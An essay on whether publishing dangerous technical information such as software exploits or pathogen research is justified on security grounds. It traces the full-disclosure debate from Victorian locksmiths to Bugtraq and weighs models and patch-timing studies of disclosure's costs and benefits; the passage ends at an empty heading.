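# Can publishing dangerous technical information be justified on security grounds?

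## What the transparency argument claims

The transparency argument is that publishing dangerous technical information lowers total harm, because publication speeds up defence while secrecy leaves the danger in place. It is an argument against security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is weak. Locksmiths debated a version of the argument in the 1850s, and computer security researchers have done so since the early 1990s. People now also use it to defend publishing attack code, research on dangerous pathogens and the trained parameters of capable AI models.

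A security researcher has found a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not) in a widely used program and has written a working exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to attack. The company behind the program has not yet issued a patch, the change that would remove the flaw. A virologist has a result that could help someone make a pathogen worse, roughly the position of two avian flu laboratories in 2011. Both can argue that anyone bent on harm will find the information anyway, and that defenders cannot prepare for something they have never heard of. But the virologist may have no counterpart to the software company, which can write a patch and send it to its customers.

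The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Calling information hazardous does not settle whether to publish it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, found no clear line in biology between safe and hazardous knowledge, since knowledge about potentially pandemic pathogens helps both people developing countermeasures and people looking for a weapon. They also thought that both openness and secrecy could backfire.

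### Hobbs and the locksmiths

In 1851, the year of the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked locks made by Bramah and by Chubb, two celebrated English firms. The Bramah lock took him sixteen days. Some people worried that talking so openly about insecure locks would teach dishonesty, and they got their answer from Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which came out in 1853. (Several hands went into the book. George Dodd put the text together, Charles Tomlinson revised it and Hobbs annotated the proofs, so the much-quoted passage may not be in Hobbs's own words.)

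The treatise argues that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than any book could teach them. Most honest owners lack this knowledge and need it, because the dishonest will be the first to use it. The treatise draws a comparison with London milk. When reports of how sellers adulterated it alarmed the reading public, timid people feared that the reports would teach the trick. Milkmen already knew it, and buyers learned to look harder at what they bought. Tomlinson's preface adds, on the authority of a Professor Cowper of King's College, that exposing the defects of English locks would push inventors to fix them. If the discussion did any harm, it would be "much more than counterbalanced by good".

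That passage contains most of the modern argument, but it rested on very little evidence. It gives no count of burglaries before or after. There is some sign that the makers responded, since the publisher asked Bramah and Chubb what they had improved after the Exhibition, and the book prints their replies. But according to a note at the front, added on Bramah's behalf, the lock Hobbs opened was forty years old and had iron sliders where the firm now used steel. Improvements to new locks did not protect households that still had the old ones.

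Price, another Victorian writer on locks, raised a sharper objection. *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* observed that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the picking method nearly twenty years earlier, but "very few people did know", which Price thought fortunate for the nation's safes. Then, Price wrote, Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". If Price was right, information can sit in a standard reference work for nearly two decades without reaching most of the people who would misuse it, until a famous demonstration brings it to their attention. Price added that the lock-picker would still need "the requisite tools and fingers", which limits how much publication can help a burglar.

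### Kerckhoffs and the stolen cipher

Thirty years after the lock treatise, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher in his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*. By his account, nobody disputed the last three, which were that the cipher suit the telegraph, that one person be able to carry and work it, and that it be easy to use. The second requirement, which was contentious, was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.

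Kerckhoffs used the word "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as the tables, code dictionaries or machines. The key, the small piece of information that correspondents share and can change when they like, stays secret. He reasoned that an army that gives the same code dictionary to many officers could lose a copy in any engagement, even without a traitor. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

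Kerckhoffs also came closer to what Hobbs had done by printing methods of breaking ciphers. He did so because he was stunned that professors were recommending, for use in war, ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he remarked that he did not think this made him a bad citizen. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, treat his article as an early model of the published attack. They highlight its argument that only officers who had learned to break ciphers would avoid the blunders that betray even good ones. It probably mattered that the ministry could act on the warning, as Kerckhoffs had heard that it was already thinking of replacing its code dictionary.

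### The mailing lists

In software, the argument grew out of a complaint that companies were slow to fix flaws in their products. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who was then running a security company, gives the publishers' side in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). In the early years of networks, people who found a vulnerability reported it quietly to the vendor, the company that made the software. From 1988 they could also report it to CERT, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready. Because CERT waited for the fix, the vendor had no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers who found them.

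In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier described an intermediate stage in which researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details. Vendors called such flaws "theoretical" and left them unfixed. Once somebody wrote an exploit, vendors released a patch very quickly.

Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 to get around this. Its welcome message disclaimed any interest in breaking into systems and gave the purpose as "defining, recognizing, and preventing use of security holes and risks". Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, contrast it with CERT, whose advisories were vague and sometimes left information out. Bugtraq at first had no moderator, so anyone who found a flaw could send the details directly to readers. Posts from NASA addresses appeared beside posts from hackers.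 The first archived message concerned a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida replied, praising it for leaving out the "legal noise".

The claim that attackers already have exploit information dates back to at least November 1994, when one subscriber remarked that vendors would rather keep it to themselves and the "hard-core burglars". Walmsley (1994), in *Re: full disclosure*, replied that many more people than the hard-core ones had it, but neither writer gave figures.

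Microsoft became the favourite target. In 1997 a free-software developer released a tool that exposed weak password protection in Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as the more secure alternative to Unix. The company said the problem was "not a security flaw", though most of the security community thought it was. Five years later Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring hackers. Goerzen and Coleman credit the years of public criticism for this change. They may well be right, although a run of very destructive computer worms in 2001 gave Microsoft another reason to act.

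This practice became known as full disclosure, which strictly means publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists. People on the lists used the term more loosely. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq at the time, insists in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that full disclosure is compatible with notifying the vendor, and reports that the list always encouraged posters to tell the vendor first. This is now called coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, often at a fixed deadline. The embargo is the period in which everyone who has been told agrees to keep quiet. Some people say "responsible disclosure" instead of coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC, as the clearing house is now called, avoids that term because vendors call finders irresponsible for publishing without a patch,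 and finders say the same of vendors who are slow to write one.

### Existence, workings and tools

"Publishing a vulnerability" can mean at least three things: announcing that a weakness exists, explaining how it works, or releasing a tool that exploits it. Much of the disagreement over full disclosure arises because one side defends one of these acts while the other criticizes a different one.

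In his history, Schneier explains why researchers moved from announcements to tools. A vendor can deny a vague announcement or dismiss a technical explanation without code as theory, but it can't do either with working code. Schneier also considers working code the only way to check that a patch does what the vendor says. The code is usually a proof of concept, a demonstration that may or may not be ready for use in an attack.

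But Schneier also saw why the tool is the most dangerous of the three to release. Once one capable person has written an exploit, anybody can copy it for free and run it without understanding it. Hobbs's readers, by contrast, needed manual dexterity. Schneier therefore thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, but he defended demonstration code written for research. He admitted that the boundary is blurred, and that some programs sold as security products do much the same job as hackers' tools.

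*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), the best-known statement of the other side, makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. Culp, then manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote it after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had caused billions of dollars of damage. According to Culp, every one of these worms used a vulnerability for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp objected to publishing such instructions, but accepted announcing that a flaw exists, which products it affects, how much damage it could do and what users should do about it, provided the patch was ready. He argued that administrators need to install the patch but don't need to know how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

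Rauch would have rejected Culp's aspirin comparison. Administrators on Bugtraq used the details to test their own networks and to write stopgap fixes while they waited for the vendor, and programmers who read them learned to avoid whole classes of mistake. Rauch supports the last point only with an impression that new exploits for one once-common kind of bug had slowed from about ten a week to a trickle. Still, the aspirin comparison doesn't account for what programmers can learn from the details.

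Bostrom makes similar distinctions outside software. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attention hazard as one where merely pointing at a dangerous idea or fact raises the risk, even if it is already "known". In an idea hazard, the general idea does harm without any detail. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Price's complaint about Hobbs concerned an attention hazard. The virologist has to consider all three, but can announce the general finding without releasing the data.

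### The argument in numbered premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in full. Put together from Hobbs and Dodd, Rauch and Schneier, it runs as follows.

1. Attackers know already or soon will, so secrecy only hides the danger.
2. Publication makes those responsible fix the weakness faster.
3. A fix exists, and it reaches the people exposed before the publication is widely misused.
4. Nothing short of publication does as well.

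Therefore publication lowers total harm, and this justifies it.

Schneier plots the danger from a vulnerability against time and calls the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger grows as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls after a patch is released, though never to zero, because many machines never get the patch. Publication raises the peak danger but, if the transparency argument is right, shortens the period of high danger. The area shrinks only if the shorter period outweighs the higher peak.

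Suppose a flaw that is kept secret does one unit of harm a month and stays open for 24 months, for a total of 24 units. If publication raises the harm to six units a month but gets the flaw closed in three months, the total is 18, and publication is better than secrecy. If closing the flaw takes five months, the total is 30, and secrecy is better. A private report with a deadline is better than either if it gets the flaw closed in four months while the harm stays at one unit a month, for a total of 4.

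The first premise determines how far the curve jumps. Rauch argues that attackers sometimes hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor hears of the flaw, and that what one person has found, another is likely to find, which is called rediscovery. Together these points make up counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would have the knowledge even without the publication. Taken strictly, the premise would mean that publication adds almost no danger. But only a few skilled attackers already have the knowledge, and in Schneier's own account the danger rises by orders of magnitude when the many unskilled ones get a tool.

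The case for the second premise is economic. A vulnerability mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Publication makes that problem worse, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw. The argument assumes that the vendor has a reputation to lose and can write a fix.

Advocates leave the third premise unstated more often than the others, and Culp's best evidence bears on it. Patches for the flaws behind the 2001 worms had been available beforehand, in some cases for as much as a year, but few people had installed them. Schneier conceded that a great many computers are not up to date. Rauch tried to do without the premise, arguing that it is better to know of a problem and have no patch than to be exposed without knowing. That is sensible advice for an administrator who can switch off the affected service, but it helps much less with something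 nobody can switch off. Schneier made an exception for such cases, opposing the publication of flaws in critical systems "that cannot be easily fixed", such as air traffic control. By that standard, publishing the virologist's result would need much more justification.

Coordinated disclosure challenges the fourth premise because it aims to get the flaw fixed before the details become public. Schneier replies that a private report with a deadline works only because the vendor believes the threat to publish. If so, the argument supports keeping that threat and sometimes carrying it out, but not publishing everything immediately. Schneier himself favoured giving the vendor a few weeks' notice.

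### Two slogans

The short form of the transparency argument is "no security through obscurity", which people usually trace to Kerckhoffs. His principle is much more modest. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can follow this principle by assuming the enemy has the design, without publishing it. Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

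*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited damage. One can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but not how hard it would be for an enemy to guess a design.

All of this is advice for the person building the system. It doesn't cover what a stranger should do after discovering an attack on a system whose builder ignored the advice. Publishing that attack first exposes the users, and whether they end up safer depends on the second and third premises, which Kerckhoffs's principle does not establish. The principle is even less relevant to weapons, because it is a rule against hiding the designs of defences, and a method for making a pathogen more dangerous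 is not such a design.

Soldiers and intelligence officers learned the opposite slogan, the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". CITP's example is a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy can't encrypt a ship, so it has to rely on hiding the route. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on this kind of secret, but the navy has no better one.

In August 2004, the law professor Peter Swire compared the two slogans in a post to Full Disclosure, an unmoderated mailing list whose subscribers largely supported the first. The post, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire 2004), asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it, and said that "both clichés are often wrong". In Swire's model, which slogan fits a given case depends on how much the disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

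## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Swire set out the two effects of disclosure, helping attackers and helping defenders, in a two-by-two table. Disclosure helps attackers mainly by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. Defenders may learn how to fix the weakness, or just that they have one. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the finished paper, lists Swire's names for the four cells.

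| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

"No security through obscurity" fits the top right cell, and "loose lips sink ships" fits the bottom left. A lot of dangerous research probably belongs in the bottom right cell, where disclosure helps both sides a great deal. The table alone isn't enough to decide what to do with that research.

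### Pits covered with leaves

The reasoning behind the rankings is easiest to follow in an early draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. Swire starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit will probably fall in, but one who jumps clear or sees a companion fall will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is.

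The value of hiding the pit depends on how well it works against a newcomer, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, and how easily they share what they learn. The owner can recover some of that value by filling in the old pits every few days and digging new ones, which makes last week's map useless. Swire combines these factors into one quantity, how close each attack is to a first attack, which the later paper calls "uniqueness".

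Mass-market software does badly on nearly every count. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them trapped so that the program freezes for good. An attacker with one copy has an eleven in twelve chance of losing it on the first try, but an attacker with a dozen copies is certain to find the open path, can do it at home without risk, and can post the answer for everyone else. Swire notes how quickly websites appear to explain the secrets of a new video game. A flaw also becomes harder to hide once there is a patch, because the company has to tell thousands or millions of people to install it and can hardly keep the news from attackers.

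Some defences on computer networks still benefit from secrecy. Burglars don't notice the hidden camera that films them, so the hundredth burglar knows no more than the first, and Swire thought the same was true of wiretaps and intrusion detection systems. Secrecy also helps protect an electricity grid, where an attacker might have to knock out several control centres at once, in the right order, and can't rehearse. Secret keys work well because they leave a repeat attacker in the same position as a first-time attacker.

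The benefit of openness depends on whether defenders can act on the information. Swire describes a security-enhancing effect, in which attacks and publicity push designers to repair a system, so it gets stronger over time. The effect disappears when no repair is available. At some points in history, the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. Publishing a cipher's weakness then would have shown more people how to read the messages without suggesting a better cipher.

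According to the Cybersecurity Wiki summary, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody has the authority to make users install a defence. An army can identify its own members and give them orders, so it gains little from public disclosure.

Swire's post to the Full Disclosure list drew much criticism. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, thought comparisons with the physical world were worthless. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire's paper used "attack" both for looking for flaws in one's own copy of a program, which researchers can restart as often as they like, and for breaking into somebody else's machine. Swire had already taken the remark about restarting as support, since his model was about the number of attempts. They agreed on the fact but disagreed about whether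 it needed a theory. Aitel also complained that the paper never defined when secrecy counts as "effective", which seems fair.

Another subscriber, Barry Fitzgerald, argued that the two camps are closer than Swire suggested, because open-source advocates only demand disclosure of programs distributed to them. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire promised to think about this and described the paper's question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies beyond ciphers.

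Adam Shostack liked the paper but raised a more practical problem in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The model has a variable for how much attackers learn from each attack, and defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions because they assume, for example, that attackers still need weeks. The model uses "high" and "low" instead of numbers, so defenders can't use it to catch the error. Swire agreed that this variable is often hard to estimate. In *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons* (2005), which announced a follow-up paper, he wrote that the decision in any given case depends on the "empirical magnitude" of the factors, which makes the model a list of things to measure.

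One of those things is how much attackers already know. Swire compared the open-source view to the strongest version of the efficient markets hypothesis, on which share prices already reflect all information, public or private. If attackers were that well informed, disclosure could not help them. But people who write software had told Swire that finding a new flaw takes considerable work and expertise. Shostack answered that attackers don't need to know everything, only enough, and that it is hard to tell how good the underground market in flaws is.

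### Why opening a system may change nothing

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked the narrower question of whether letting outsiders inspect a system affects its security. Supporters of open-source software said that open code made flaws easier for users to find and fix, while sellers of closed software said that it also made them easier for attackers to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that under quite reasonable assumptions both were right and the two effects cancel.

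Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* models a large program with many bugs, which testers find at random. The chance that bug number i remains after t tests is e^(−E_i·t), where E_i is larger for bugs that are easier to trigger, so the easy bugs tend to go first. Summed over the remaining bugs, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is roughly K/t over a wide range of t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. It therefore takes about 10,000 hours of testing to get a program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures.

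Suppose closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.) If λ is 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find takes fifty. If the defenders had tested the open system for t hours before it was closed, the attacker's success rate would fall from K/t to K/(λt). But if the defenders also have to test the closed system, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours of open testing. Replacing t with t/λ makes the attacker's rate K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again. The defenders remove fewer bugs, but this is exactly offset by the attacker's greater difficulty in finding the ones that remain.

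Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson compares the result to the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, which states that any well-behaved auction raises the same amount on average under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile phone spectrum raised very different sums, and the theorem was useful because economists could use it to see which conditions to check. Likewise, anyone who thinks that openness favours defenders, or attackers, should be able to say which of Anderson's assumptions fails.

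When an outsider publishes a particular flaw, the most obviously false assumption is that it will be fixed immediately. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay installing a patch that could stop a critical system from working. In one of Anderson's own cases, the vendor spent the whole notice period arguing internally about which department was to blame. In another, vendors told their customers that the published attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

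Bugs aren't independent either, because finding one can help people find others. Banks used special cryptographic processors to protect cash machine PINs for about twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry took any notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others knew where to look for similar flaws and soon found many more, and the processors lost most of their value as protection. The similarity between bugs sometimes favours defenders, since they can use better programming tools to tackle a whole family of mistakes at once, but that is much easier in software than in hardware installed in a bank.

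Anderson also shows how a large number of bugs can favour the attacker. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove only about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is roughly one in a thousand. Anderson credits Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, with the "disturbing" conclusion that disclosing and fixing flaws might then do net harm, because patched software would be hardly any safer while unpatched software would become trivial to attack. The argument depends on attackers seldom finding the same flaw as the person who reported it.

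In Anderson's ideal case, attackers and defenders search equally well. *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, by the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), models a government and a terrorist group that both look for weak targets but may differ in how well they search. Releasing general information, such as performance data on equipment, speeds up both searches. If the government's side finds and fixes weaknesses faster, release lowers its expected losses despite helping the terrorists, because the longer the terrorists search, the more good targets they find already defended. For example, outside analysts used public data on fingerprint readers to find a weakness in the American border identification system and a remedy that works even if terrorists know about it.

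Shapiro and Siegel are more cautious about releasing facts on a single known weakness. They favour it when it would greatly improve the defence, when the attackers probably know already and when the political backlash would be small. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals through Washington, so discussing it reveals little. But if airport tests routinely missed some class of explosive, terrorists would need substantial research to find that out, and the government should keep it secret. Releasing facts about a weakness can also lead attackers to switch to a target that the government values more.

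Shapiro and Siegel expect governments to have the analytical advantage most of the time, because governments can draw on universities and think tanks and an underground cell can't. That sounds right for small terrorist groups, but it is much less obvious when the attacker is a state with its own laboratories.

### Who gains from a scientific result

Most of this theory is about systems that somebody can repair. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework for research in general, after a dispute over whether OpenAI should have withheld its text-generating model GPT-2. They thought people in that dispute were borrowing conclusions from software without checking whether the same conditions applied.

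In the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, through their own discovery or from other attackers. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply the result, which depends on whether they will read and understand it and whether they would still need money, equipment or further knowledge to use it. Some defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector can help someone evade it.

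The same two factors apply to defenders. A warning is redundant if everyone can already see the only way of misusing a technology, and valuable if there are many hidden weaknesses and this is one of them. Then come questions that apply to defenders alone:

- How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness built into the fundamentals of the system?
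- What does it cost to spread the solution? A website's owner can change the code centrally. New locks have to go on one door at a time.

Researchers often also argue that another group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", since otherwise every group can use another group's plans to justify publishing, and nobody holds back. I think this is right for setting a norm, though a researcher who holds back alone may still see a rival publish a month later.

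The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the result but not capable enough to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Goldilocks zone. An attacker's gain is roughly the chance that they could apply the knowledge multiplied by the chance that they would not have discovered it. This product is small for an amateur who can't follow the paper and for a top laboratory that would have made the discovery anyway.

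The width of the zone depends on what someone publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, the zone extends upward to nearly everyone else with the skill to use it. Ready-made exploit code extends it downward to people with almost no skill. Parts of the same publication can also have different zones. In AI, the insight helps strong groups that lacked it, the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained weights help people who couldn't afford the computing power.

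Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing software flaws is unusually likely to help defenders more than attackers. Such flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries, vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and vendors can distribute it cheaply over the internet. Publication can be harder to justify outside software, as a 2003 case shows. A computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building, and admitted that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The framework lends their criticism some support, because owners all over the world would have had to replace locks by hand.

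Nuclear engineering is an extreme case of research that helps attackers more than defenders. If scientists had published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, since knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Research on viruses is less one-sided, and the balance depends on the virus. Publication may well be justified when a treatment could follow reasonably soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there was still no vaccine for HIV when they wrote.

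### An illustration: one flaw, 100 days or 65

The following calculation illustrates the trade-off. Its numbers are only examples, although researchers have measured an effect of about 35 days, the gap used here, when studying how disclosure changes the time vendors take to patch.

Suppose somebody finds a flaw. If the finder keeps it secret, the vendor patches it after 100 days. If the finder publishes it on the first day, the vendor patches it after 65. Attackers who don't know about the flaw rediscover it at a constant rate r per day, so on average they would need 1/r days. Count a day as exposed if attackers know about the flaw and there is no patch yet. Publication then gives 65 exposed days, and the expected number under secrecy is

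100 − (1 − e^(−100r))/r

The term after the minus sign is the average number of days, out of the 100, on which attackers are still ignorant. Publication takes all of those days away from the defenders but brings the patch 35 days sooner. It helps the defenders only if the attackers would otherwise have been ignorant for fewer than 35 days.

| Rediscovery rate r | Mean time to rediscovery | Secret, patch on day 100 | Published, patch on day 65 | Private report, patch on day 65 |
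| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 37 exposed days | 65 | 17 |
| 0.0266 | 38 days | 65 | 65 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 80 | 65 | 46 |

Secrecy is clearly better at r = 0.01, and publication is clearly better at r = 0.05. They break even at about r = 0.027, when attackers take around 38 days on average to find the flaw themselves. Only the ratios matter, so if both patches took ten times as long, the break-even would be around 380 days.

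This version favors publication because it treats an exposed day as equally harmful whether one attacker has rediscovered the flaw or everybody has read about it. Suppose publication multiplies the daily harm by some factor m, so that its total harm is 65m. The harm under secrecy can never exceed 100, even if attackers find the flaw on the first day. So once m is above 100/65, or about 1.54, publication does more harm than secrecy at every rediscovery rate. Even at m = 1.2, publication does less harm only if attackers would find the flaw within about 22 days on average. Schneier thought that the danger rises by orders of magnitude when unskilled attackers get a tool. If that is even roughly right, releasing a working exploit on the first day does far more harm than secrecy. Announcing that a flaw exists, without details, might keep m below the limit.

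The last column shows a private report with a deadline. If the deadline also gets the patch out by day 65, a private report is better than publication for any value of r, because the patch date is the same and attackers still have to find the flaw themselves. At r = 0.05, it is better even if the patch doesn't arrive until day 84. The case for immediate publication therefore depends on vendors who would ignore the deadline, as some of Anderson's did, or on users who can protect themselves before there is a patch.

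If no patch will ever exist, publication cannot shorten the wait for one, and it removes the delay that secrecy imposes on attackers. That delay is 1/r days on average, which is 100 days at r = 0.01, or ten years if attackers would take ten years to find the result on their own. A virologist could fairly reply that publication might itself lead to a vaccine that nobody would otherwise have made. The virologist would then have to argue that a vaccine is likely and say roughly how soon it would arrive, since the attackers' head start begins on the day of publication.

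The calculation leaves out slow installation of patches, but this may not change the comparison much. Releasing a patch reveals to attackers that there was a flaw, so unpatched machines are exposed afterwards in either case. If installation takes equally long in both cases, it adds the same amount of exposure to each. The amounts differ if the original publication included exploit code that attackers would not otherwise have had.

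However, users' own precautions, such as switching off the affected service or watching for intruders, lower m. If they halve the harm on each exposed day, publication causes the equivalent of 32.5 days of harm, which is less than secrecy causes even at r = 0.01. So m could be below 1 for a network with alert administrators and well above 1 for one without them.

The calculation also covers only one flaw. Anderson, like Schneier, thought that without the threat of eventual disclosure "little may get done". Publishing today may therefore make the vendor fix the next flaw faster, a gain that these 65 days would not include.

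Exposed days measure only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the other benefits of open science out of their framework, including economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and public oversight of science. Those benefits could justify publishing a result that makes attacks somewhat more likely, but its authors would then have to defend publication by citing them, not by claiming that it makes people safer.

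## Does publication make vendors fix faster?

The 35-day gap in that illustration comes from the best-known test of the second premise, that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. Whether publication has this effect depends on what share of its customers' losses a vendor bears and how much publication raises that share.

Suppose an unpatched flaw costs a vendor's customers $100,000 a month in total, and the vendor bears 5% of that through lost sales and support calls. Releasing the patch a month earlier would cost $20,000 in overtime. That is worth it for the vendor and customers together, but the vendor would be spending $20,000 to save $5,000. If somebody then publishes the flaw, more attackers use it and the customers' losses double. The customers also know whom to blame, so the vendor's share rises to 15%. The vendor now stands to lose $30,000 a month, so it pays for the overtime.

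Neither change alone would have been enough. If losses had doubled but the vendor's share of them had stayed the same, the vendor would have paid $10,000. If its share had risen without any extra attacks, it would have paid $15,000. Publication may therefore work partly by hurting the customers it is supposed to protect. A credible threat to publish could push the vendor to act just as well, without the extra attacks.

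### What the patch records show

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether vendors behave this way in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, covering 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. Since one vulnerability often affects several companies' products, the data contained 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

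The study used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor with no patch yet will release one at a given moment, and how that chance changes with the severity of the flaw or with its becoming public. The model can also include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended. Leaving those out would make vendors look faster than they were.

Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any moment, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by 35 days on average. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. An earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated a similar increase in likelihood, 137%, but a smaller time saving of almost 29 days.

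They also found that vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT had better lines of communication with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. If so, a clear report from a trusted sender can speed up a patch before anyone publishes the flaw.

All of this describes vendors of more than twenty years ago, before monthly patches and paid rewards for reporting flaws were common.

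### Which flaws get published

Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzed data that the same researchers had made available, covering 2001 to 2003 and drawn from the US National Vulnerability Database. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, Jones (2016) first plotted how long flaws went without a patch. In the raw curves, publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about, which is the opposite of what the transparency argument predicts.

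Jones's explanation is that finders tend to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix the most serious flaws first. Vendors would then fix privately reported flaws faster even if privacy did nothing to speed up the fixes. This is a selection problem, because people decide whether to publish a flaw based on features that also affect how quickly the vendor will fix it.

Jones then fitted a hazard model that allowed for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that patches took about 35% longer on average after private disclosure. (The match with the 35 days is a coincidence.) The difference was around 90% for flaws with low severity scores but only 13% for those with high scores. Jones called the averaging "hand waving", calculated no confidence bounds and described the model's fit as very poor. In a later model with a somewhat better fit, the average was 63%.

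A more serious problem is that Jones's model supports the opposite of Jones's conclusion, unless the disclosure variable was coded in reverse of how Jones describes it. When the event in a hazard model is the release of a patch, a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner. Jones's output fits that reading, since severity and open-source development both have positive coefficients, and Arora and colleagues found that both are associated with faster patching. Jones describes the disclosure variable as 1 for private and 0 for public, and its net effect is also positive. Taken literally, this means that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster, even after the adjustment.

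The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence about direction. But on either reading, the difference between public and private disclosure nearly disappears for severe flaws, which do most of the damage. This makes sense if vendors hurry to fix those anyway. In the earlier illustration, the vendor patched on day 65 after publication. If secrecy would have delayed the patch by 13%, publication brings it forward by about eight days. Publication then reduces exposure only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw in less than eight days.

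Factors other than severity could also distort the comparison. A finder may publish out of frustration with a vendor that would have been slow anyway, which makes publication look less effective than it is. Others may publish because attacks have already started or because the vendor has said that a patch is nearly ready. In those cases the patch arrives soon after publication but not because of it. Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain, and nobody has assigned flaws to publication or secrecy at random.

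### Ninety days

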